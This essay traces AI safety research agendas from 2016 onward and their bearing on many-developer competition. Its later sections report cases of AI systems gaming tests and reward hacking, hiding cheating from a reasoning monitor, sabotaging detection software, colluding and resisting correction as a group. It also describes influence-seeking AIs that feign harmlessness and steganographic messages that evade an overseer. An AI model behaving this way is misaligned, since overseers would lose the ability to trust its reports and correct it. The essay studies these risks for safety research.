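| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| Too little knowledge | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
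| Too little knowledge | Robustness to distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having met one |

Scalable oversight is a problem for a cleaning robot because the best measure of a clean office might be how happy the user would be after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can inspect the office that closely after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The proposed experiment was to show a program its reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts and see whether it still learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw every reward.

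*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists safe exploration as one of its problems. Its example is someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is enough to choose the safer option, and the paper argues that programs should use such knowledge too. Engineers usually write a rule for each known danger instead, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid.

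Distributional shift means that a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Some of the team had seen this in their own speech recognisers, which did badly on noisy recordings after training on clean ones. The recognisers were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions, which is dangerous because people then have no reason to check for mistakes.

### Why a penalty for change backfires

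A designer worried that a robot will break a particular vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But an office contains too many breakable things to list, and an objective that mentions only the task gives everything else no value, so the robot will do any amount of damage for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues hoped for a remedy that would work across tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

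The simplest remedy is to penalise all change:

score = task reward − *λ* × *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start, *s*ₜ is its state now, *d* is the distance between them, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. But offices also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, and this robot would try to prevent those changes too.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path while a worker drinks a cup of coffee. Going round the vase earns 9 points, and crashing through it earns 10 because it is faster. Going round the vase and also keeping the worker away from the coffee takes longer and earns 8.5. The robot loses 3 points for each altered object other than the box.

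| Plan | Score against the starting state | Score against a robot that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 6 | 9 |
| Knock the vase over | 4 | 7 |
| Go round it and guard the coffee | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The middle column shows the failure. The robot does best by guarding the coffee, since a full cup is how the day began.

The last column uses a passive baseline. The penalty becomes *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ′), where *s*ₜ′ is the state the office would be in by now if the robot had done nothing. The worker would have drunk the coffee anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for an empty cup and a 3-point penalty for a full one, and the sensible plan now scores highest.

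But doing nothing can cause harm, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the robot's behavior with a clumsy but safe way of doing the job, and improving from there. The result also depends on how the designers describe the office. For example, a spinning fan may count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

A more serious flaw is that the passive baseline counts the benefits of the task as damage. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the second MIRI agenda, illustrates this with an AI that builds a house. If the owner moves in, the world differs more from one without the house, so the AI gets a better score by keeping the owner out. The same thing happens in the office if the box contains the worker's lunch. Delivering it and letting the worker eat it scores 6, while delivering it and then keeping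 the worker away scores 8.5.

Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting whatever follows causally from achieving the goal. If the goal is to build a house, living in it would be exempt, but stripping the neighbours' houses for materials would not. This rule doesn't quite match what people want, because it would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house but not paying for bricks. So they also wanted the AI to ask its operator about possible effects.

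Another idea was to penalise the power to cause change. An existing measure of this, empowerment, is roughly the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. But it measures precise control rather than impact. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone writes down the agent's every move, the agent gets the maximum score, although little happens. An agent penalised for empowerment might even break the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

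Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, since nobody needs to prevent an effect that everyone likes. A complete solution would require the robot to understand what people want. What had looked like a small engineering problem about a vase thus leads back to value learning, one of the harder topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

### The case for practical problems

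Most public discussion of AI accidents had concerned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion did not need such extreme scenarios, and that they could make it speculative and imprecise. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

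"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that safety problems would grow because of three trends: reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, programs and their surroundings were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining more autonomy. A speech recogniser's mistakes can do only limited harm, but a program that controls an industrial process may do harm that people can't correct in time.

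"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" paired each problem with an experiment that researchers could begin at once. For side effects, it proposed a simulated room where a program has to move a block past vases without being told to avoid them, with the vases in different places each time. The paper argued that such empirical work would help with a broad range of risks, both short-term and long-term. It described the risk of larger accidents as harder to gauge but still called it prudent to prepare for them.

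"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" placed MIRI in a "futurist community" together with the Future of Humanity Institute. Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had studied problems that might arise in very advanced AI, including a few of their own, but "at a more philosophical level" and without much attention to modern machine learning. This is a fair description of MIRI's 2014 agenda, but it was slightly out of date, because MIRI (2016) had announced a machine-learning programme the month before. The two groups were also closer than the "futurist" label suggests. MIRI thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions about its new programme. Amodei and colleagues thanked Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's new paper, and credited Stuart Armstrong with an earlier discussion of side effects.

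An earlier list had covered near and distant problems side by side. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, first published their article in 2015 to accompany an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. It includes unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and the legal liability of carmakers. Its computer-science problems fall under four headings:

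- verification, or "Did I build the system right?"
- validity, or "Did I build the right system?"
- security against people who try to manipulate the system
- control, or "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The discussion of validity covers what is also called reward hacking, using an example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to collect as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.

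Russell and colleagues then went through the same four headings for AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. They included several topics from MIRI's first agenda, such as corrigibility, reasoning about logical consequences, and proofs about systems that rewrite themselves. They argued that a non-negligible chance of such AI arriving is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. Amodei and colleagues needed this argument less, because they had chosen problems worth solving even if superintelligence never came.

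### MIRI's eight topics

MIRI described its first agenda as neutral about whether advanced AI would resemble machine learning. In its second, MIRI asked what would happen if methods like those of 2016 turned out to be enough to build advanced AI. Three people, half of MIRI's research team, planned to spend at least a year working mainly on this question.

Taylor gave the reasons in a 2017 MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The agenda assumed that future systems would look like more powerful versions of existing ones, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building "task-directed" AI was a good idea. Such an AI does a fairly concrete job, such as curing cancer, with some human help, and doesn't try to work out what is good for humanity. Taylor wasn't confident in all three assumptions but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention. A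 commenter on *MIRI update and fundraising case* called the scenario "relatively pessimistic" because it left little time for research and only poorly understood systems to study.

Taylor and colleagues chose eight topics, and about half of them correspond to one of the five problems:

| Topic | Example | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that has seen only house cats asks about a lion | Distributional shift |
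| Robust human imitation | A program draws as a person would, with no hidden additions | None |
| Informed oversight | A program that writes stories also reports what it copied | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A robot puts a sandwich in the room, not a picture of one | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | A program makes burritos of a normal size, not tiny cheap ones | None |
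| Impact measures | A builder leaves the neighbours' houses standing | Side effects |
| Mild optimization | A robot is satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system has no reason to prevent its own shutdown | Side effects, in passing |

Of the five problems on Amodei and colleagues' list, only safe exploration has no counterpart on Taylor and colleagues' list. Where the lists overlap, the emphasis often differs. Amodei and colleagues worried that human judgement is scarce, while Taylor and colleagues worried that it might be wrong. Taylor and colleagues imagined a program that draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the least significant digits of each image. Those digits should look random anyway, so even an overseer much cleverer than the program can't detect the message without the key.

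The main difference is the standard a solution has to meet. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work in systems far more capable than any that existed. They ruled out any long-term solution that depends on the AI not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a certain strategy. They also considered methods unsatisfactory if they work in theory but cost too much in practice.

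Some of the suggestions in *Concrete Problems* fail this test. One was to leave a tempting loophole in a system and set an alarm to go off if the system tries to exploit it. Amodei and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap, but still thought it could reduce the risk or help with diagnosis.

Taylor and colleagues also attempted a deeper answer to reward hacking, which they traced to objectives that refer to a system's sensors and not to the world. In their example, programmers put a real sandwich in a room and record the AI's internal description of that situation. The AI then scores any later situation by how closely its description matches:

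*U*(*S*) = −‖*φ*(*S*) − *φ*(*G*)‖²

Here *G* is the situation with the real sandwich, *S* is the one the AI is scoring, and *φ* turns each into a short list of numbers. The designers choose *φ* so that these numbers predict what the AI would observe after any further action. A photograph held in front of the camera then scores badly, because moving the camera would reveal that it is only a photograph.

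But an AI could plug its sensors into a virtual world that fakes every later observation too. To rule this out, Taylor and colleagues proposed that *φ* should never change abruptly. Just before the AI enters the virtual world, it can still look around and see no sandwich, so its description is far from *G*. If the description can't jump, it will still be far from *G* just afterwards. They thought this was worth exploring but hadn't worked it out formally.

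For ambiguous cases, the goal was a guarantee that, after some period, a system makes no significant mistakes. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning comes close in simple settings. The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far, answers only when all the rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If there are *N* possible rules and one of them always matches the person's answers, each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most *N* − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer.

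The guarantee fails if the true rule isn't among the candidates, which is likely in the real world. Efficient versions existed only for sets of rules much simpler than those a neural network can represent. MIRI had set a standard that nobody knew how to meet, and in an August strategy update it said it expected only modest progress on this agenda that year (MIRI 2016).

### How many projects do these lists assume?

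*Concrete Problems* addresses "the designer" and the machine-learning community, so Amodei and colleagues did have many developers in mind. Readers often associate the paper with the industry-wide picture of AI progress, partly because of where its team worked, but it does not discuss rival laboratories, one project's lead or the speed of a takeoff.

The way Amodei and colleagues treated mistakes suited a world of many developers. They pointed out that companies can notice a badly designed advertising system and replace it, losing some revenue. They also warned that small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems in general, so one developer's carelessness would hurt the others. Both points assume that people survive accidents and learn from them. That could also be true in the years before a single project pulled ahead, and they did not predict whether one would.

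MIRI's second agenda doesn't discuss rival projects either, but Taylor's talk hints at both the single-project and industry-wide views. She hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could build more ambitious systems under less time pressure. This suggests that one careful project might make the world safe for everyone. She also wanted a safe system not to need much more computing power than "competing systems", which matters only if there are competitors. Paul Christiano, who had supplied many of the agenda's initial ideas, made this requirement central to his own work.

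Russell and colleagues raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion without asking how many projects would take part. They quoted a panel of AI researchers from 2008 and 2009 that was mostly sceptical of the idea but recommended more research on it. The number of projects does come up in a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which people at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, helped to compile. It lists three conditions that would make it more likely for several projects to take off at once: a slow takeoff, widely shared tools and ideas, and no need for specialised hardware or other scarce resources. It also says that competitors might cause more accidents because nobody wants to lose, or might keep one another in check. It leaves both the likelihood of simultaneous takeoffs and the effect of competition on safety as questions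 for further research.

### Do problems in weak systems last?

Studying existing systems is useful for long-term safety only if their problems resemble those of later systems. Yudkowsky had argued that the problem of controlling AI changes in kind once AI becomes more capable than people. It follows, as *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* concludes, that experiments alone can't show that a solution works, so researchers should first find a deductive argument that it will generalise, and only then test it.

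The objection applies separately to problems and to solutions, and reward hacking is a good case for examining both. By 2016 researchers had already seen it in very simple systems. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Reinforcement-learning programs were winning video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems grew more complex, for the same reason that longer computer programs contain more bugs. They also expected that a program that had found an easy source of reward would tend to keep using it.

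The prediction held up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. The rate was below 1 per cent on a second set, where, unlike in the first, the model generally couldn't see the scoring code. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked whether the user wanted such behaviour, the model said no.

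That answer marks a change since 2016. A program that exploits a glitch in a video game has no knowledge of what its designers intended, but the 2025 model could correctly describe its user's intention and cheated anyway, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example about smiles and happiness.

The evidence on solutions is less encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to make its programs quit before the tests could run. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a weaker model could detect it. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning them, so the penalty would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the written reasoning.

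Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the software 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating there. None of the remedies on the 2016 lists resembles this one.

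*Concrete Problems* was right that reward hacking would outlast the weak systems in which researchers first saw it, and the sceptics were right to distrust remedies that had passed only simple tests. In all these cases, people could still discover the cheating by inspecting the code or the reasoning, so the experiments can't show what happens when a system cheats in ways its developers can't recognise.

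## What new safety problem appears when many competitors build AI at once?

When many developers compete, a safe AI system can work as intended and still fail to protect people, because customers and investors may prefer an unsafe one that does more for less money. Christiano described this problem in his November 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment.

### Prosaic AGI and the cost of caution

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Christiano called AGI prosaic if developers build it with known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance of this above 10 per cent, mainly because learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of thought.

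Christiano expected developers to train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate. Profit is easy to calculate, so he imagined an automated company trained to maximise it. The company might start by selling goods more cheaply than its human competitors, and later influence governments, manipulate people or extort money. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and reward, and the law could restrain it while it was weak. Both safeguards would fail once such companies became stronger than their owners and the police. Nobody knew how to train one to serve its shareholders' real interests.

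Developers could respond by handicapping their systems, for example by requiring a person's approval for their actions, but this would make the systems less useful. In a later interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. Its owners can either trust it or reject every design they don't understand, including the best ones.

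Even if every developer agrees to accept this handicap, any of them can gain an advantage by quietly dropping it, and a few people may prefer a world run by AI. If the unrestricted systems are much more capable, a small number of defectors could overtake the cautious majority. Christiano thought people would probably cope with this, but that the risk was unacceptably high. The problem would be worse if AI advanced quickly or if many separate groups were developing it.

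### How fast could a careless minority take over?

An example with invented numbers shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that careless developers hold 5 per cent of the resources that AI systems manage, and cautious developers hold the other 95 per cent. The careless group grows 10 per cent a month faster, so each month the ratio between the groups changes by a factor of 1.1. The cautious group starts out 19 times as large, so the careless group draws level after

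ln 19 / ln 1.1 ≈ 31 months

If its advantage is 2 per cent a month, this takes about 149 months, or a little over twelve years.

| Growth advantage per month | Careless group starts with 5 per cent | Careless group starts with 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 31 months | 48 months |
| 2 per cent | 149 months | 232 months |
| 0.5 per cent | 590 months | 921 months |

Reducing the careless group's starting share by four-fifths increases the time until the crossing by about half, while reducing its growth advantage by four-fifths makes that time almost five times as long. Persuading more developers to be careful therefore helps less than reducing the advantage developers gain by being careless.

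The same handicap also matters sooner when everything grows quickly. If safe systems grow at nine-tenths the rate of unsafe ones, the careless group catches up after its resources have doubled about 42 times. That would take more than 800 years if they doubled every two decades, as the world economy recently has, but three and a half years if they doubled every month. Physical limits would probably stop the growth before 42 doublings. If safe systems grow only half as fast, the careless group catches up after eight or nine.

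The example assumes that nobody stops the defectors and that the cautious developers keep their precautions. A government might shut the defectors down. But cautious developers who see that they are losing may also drop their precautions, and the cautious majority would then disappear sooner than in the table.

Christiano concluded that a safe system has to be competitive, meaning it costs only slightly more than an unsafe one and is nearly as capable. He also wanted methods to be secure, so that they keep working when someone tries to break them, and scalable, so that they keep working as the underlying AI improves.

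He later explained why competitiveness might be enough. Suppose that people whose AIs serve them well control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1 per cent. The people can split into 99 groups, each with as much as the rogue AI, and each can copy whatever it does to gain influence. They should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. This fails if people can't copy the rogue AI's strategy without seriously harming themselves. Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that people need breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. A rogue AI could therefore poison the atmosphere, a strategy its human competitors couldn't safely copy.

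Some MIRI researchers doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI, and thought the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it's very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible method. He thought that if prosaic AGI really can't be aligned, developers should find out early, because they would then have to rely on cooperation to avoid a disaster.

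### A race to finish first

Competition can also make developers careless before anyone has a working system. Three years before Christiano's essay, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had described this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
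- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity and runs from 0 to 1. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and cutting corners on safety helps little.

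Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* of them, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

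*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The number of teams affects only the loss. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness and has less reason to be careful.

The results also depend on what the teams know. With *μ* at 3 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

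| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Only its own | 15 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Everyone's | 30 per cent | 54 per cent |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.4 means a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more means none. This supports the single-project strategy of getting far enough ahead to be careful, if a careful team can get that far ahead.

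Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the five-team figures from 40, 50 and 54 per cent to 0, 17 and 33 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries, and reduce their number by merging. Adding teams can also reduce risk. If teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

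The model shares one assumption with the single-project picture, which is that the race ends when the first AI appears. In an industry-wide race, a developer who cuts corners on safety wins customers this year and faces the same choice next year. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Real developers disagree about that, and a team that underestimates the danger will take more risks than the model predicts.

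### Failures without a culprit

In both the race model and the example of the careless minority, someone skimps on safety. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how things could go wrong without anyone obviously to blame.

In the first half of his account, the trouble comes from goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, which is easy to measure, but badly for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap. Companies pursue profit and eventually find that manipulating customers is more profitable than serving them. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People notice and correct the early failures, but the system becomes too complicated to correct without more AI, which again pursues something measurable. People may be getting richer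 throughout, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

The second half of *What failure looks like* is more violent. Training may produce systems that seek influence, since doing well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems have reason to be useful and look harmless while people can still shut them down. Some fail early and visibly, but if people deal with every small failure, they may never get a warning large enough to provoke a serious response. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to misbehave, which disrupts others, and the failures spread faster than people can recover. A commenter complained that readers thought the story involved no violence, although AIs that ended up controlling armies could use them.

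Christiano expected much the same problems to occur inside a single laboratory if takeoff were fast enough. Having many developers mainly makes it harder to see who ought to stop the process.

Critch and Krueger argued that safety research had concentrated on one person instructing one AI, and that this situation wouldn't last. Other people would demand a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would have reason to imitate it. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. It resembles Hanson's picture of an industry where innovations spread, but their conclusion for research was that even if everyone could make an AI do what its owner wants, these AIs could still harm people through their interactions.

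In one example, a company deploys an AI that manages other people's machine-learning projects. The AI is safe because it lacks one crucial ability. A second group then publishes an algorithm that provides that ability. The AI finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built a dangerous system.

The "flash crash" of May 2010 resembled this problem on a smaller scale. Trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) notes that people were able to reverse the damage, then tells a fictional story in which they can't. Competing firms buy software that manages companies better than people do. The most automated firms prefer to trade with one another because they can make deals faster, and firms that insist on keeping human workers go bankrupt.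 Eventually the automated firms supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, and people depend on them too much to switch them off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because both depend on people's work. In the United States, labour income has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages would have much less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

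Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another. A state could protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the money on changing the law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but gradually lose almost all say in economic decisions. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

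One objection is that an AI that truly served its owner would warn the owner that this was happening. It probably would, but a company owner who responded by keeping human managers would lose ground to owners who didn't, like the cautious majority in the earlier example. A warning helps only if many people can act on it together, and both the argument and the objection are weakest on how well they could do this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause in progress would give laws and institutions time to adapt.

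### Cheating that spreads between agents

Until recently, the main evidence about harmful interactions between AI systems came from stock markets and thought experiments. Companies now run teams of AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision and read and build on one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems* can spread through such a team. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass or special-case the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code just to pass it.

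Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. When Vaid put them in teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

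Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. Seeing a cheat may have both shown agents how to pass the test and suggested that passing it that way was allowed.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. Yet all 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem followed the rules, so the cheating did not carry over in this setting.

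Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned the others early. With one cheater in a team and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Vaid also cites a study in which agents reported a cheat to the others but had no way to stop it.

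Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start on their own. There is some evidence of spontaneous outbreaks. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of a group of agents working on mathematical proofs at Google's AI laboratory found a way to fool the checking software. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

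In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues from several such cases that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. He cites a result that agents who each accept correction can resist it as a group, so solving MIRI's shutdown problem for one agent wouldn't solve it for a thousand. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. They coordinated through channels nobody had intended them to use, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring and weakened the models' safeguards for these tests, so the case is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

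The agents in these cases were supposed to be working together, or at least for the same organisation, so the cases are not direct evidence about rival companies' AIs. They do show that a fault can pass from one system to another without anyone putting it into the second, as Critch and Krueger feared.

### What each picture asks of alignment

In the single-project picture, alignment has to work the first time, because nobody can correct the winning AI's mistakes. But safety measures that slow the winner down are a competitive problem only until it has won. After that, it has no rivals and can be slow and careful.

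If progress is industry-wide, no single system has to be perfect, because the others can help contain it, much as the police contain criminals without making every citizen honest. A company that finishes a few months late loses some customers but can still help shape the future. Both points hold only if attack is not much easier than defence, a condition close to the one Yudkowsky doubted in 2006.

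In the industry-wide picture, competition continues after AI surpasses people, so alignment also has to last indefinitely without making AIs much less competitive. An AI that spends a tenth of its income on human welfare grows more slowly than one that spends nothing. AIs may pick up new goals from one another, and most changes to a goal that is good for people will make it worse for them.

Christiano guessed in 2018 that without competition the problem might be only about a third as large. Some of it would remain, he thought, because people would still hurry to use AI in order to be richer next year.

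### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

The hope that many AIs will restrain one another depends on their remaining rivals, but Wei Dai, commenting on *What failure looks like*, argued that they might not. People in large organisations waste much of their effort on disagreements and on watching one another. AIs could avoid this by combining their goals or becoming copies of each other, so an AI-run company's advantage would grow with its size. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others would allow them in order to get ahead. One AI might end up running a whole country's economy and use it to dominate everyone else, in which case an industry with many competitors would still lead to a singleton, but more slowly.

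Christiano answered that this was one of many things that could make the outcome worse, and that it didn't change the broad outline of his account. That is a reasonable defence of his account, but it doesn't refute Dai's point. Critch and Krueger's worry about automated companies is also more serious if the companies can merge.

MIRI's agenda includes programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. They offer Dai some support, because AIs might use the same ability to make agreements that exclude people. But the proof of cooperation covers short programs with a known form. Nobody can yet read the goals of a large neural network from its code, so two such AIs would have trouble checking each other's promises.

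Rivalry also gives AIs reasons not to merge. If one AI can defeat any single competitor but not all of them together, the others do best by combining against it, as states have often done against the strongest among them. AIs with different goals can also come into conflict. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave several agents slightly different instructions for the same piece of software. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some resorted to sabotage. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals in a simulated business. Developers risk collusion if they train agents to cooperate and conflict if they train them to compete.

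Even a lasting balance of power protects people only if some of the powerful AIs care about them. European states kept one another in check for much of the nineteenth century, yet in the 1880s they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa. The argument that many AIs are safer than one therefore depends on some of them being aligned, though perhaps not all.

Vaid's experiments provide a small piece of evidence that models from different developers have different weaknesses. Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't show that one company's models are reliably better, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with an AI from a different model family, so that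 whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

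## Who was meant to solve the problems once many companies were building AI?

Christiano's competitive methods would help only if the companies building AI used them. MIRI's 2014 agenda was written for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers outside AI companies. These researchers could spend years on problems that had no commercial use and might matter only decades later, and they lost no money if they concluded that a design was hopeless. But they had no advanced systems to study and no say in what anyone built.

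*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* addressed machine-learning researchers everywhere, thousands of people who could run experiments on real systems and check one another's results. Those at universities could also publish a bad finding about a company's product without asking the company. They could show that a remedy failed, but couldn't make anyone delay a release until there was a better remedy.

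### OpenAI's choice between the two pictures

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

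This still assumed a single project, though under a different owner. By the end of the year the founders had moved to the industry-wide view. A passage quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, a 2023 post on Philip Greenspun's blog, describes them discussing over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. They preferred many independent systems, which they thought would keep one another in check.

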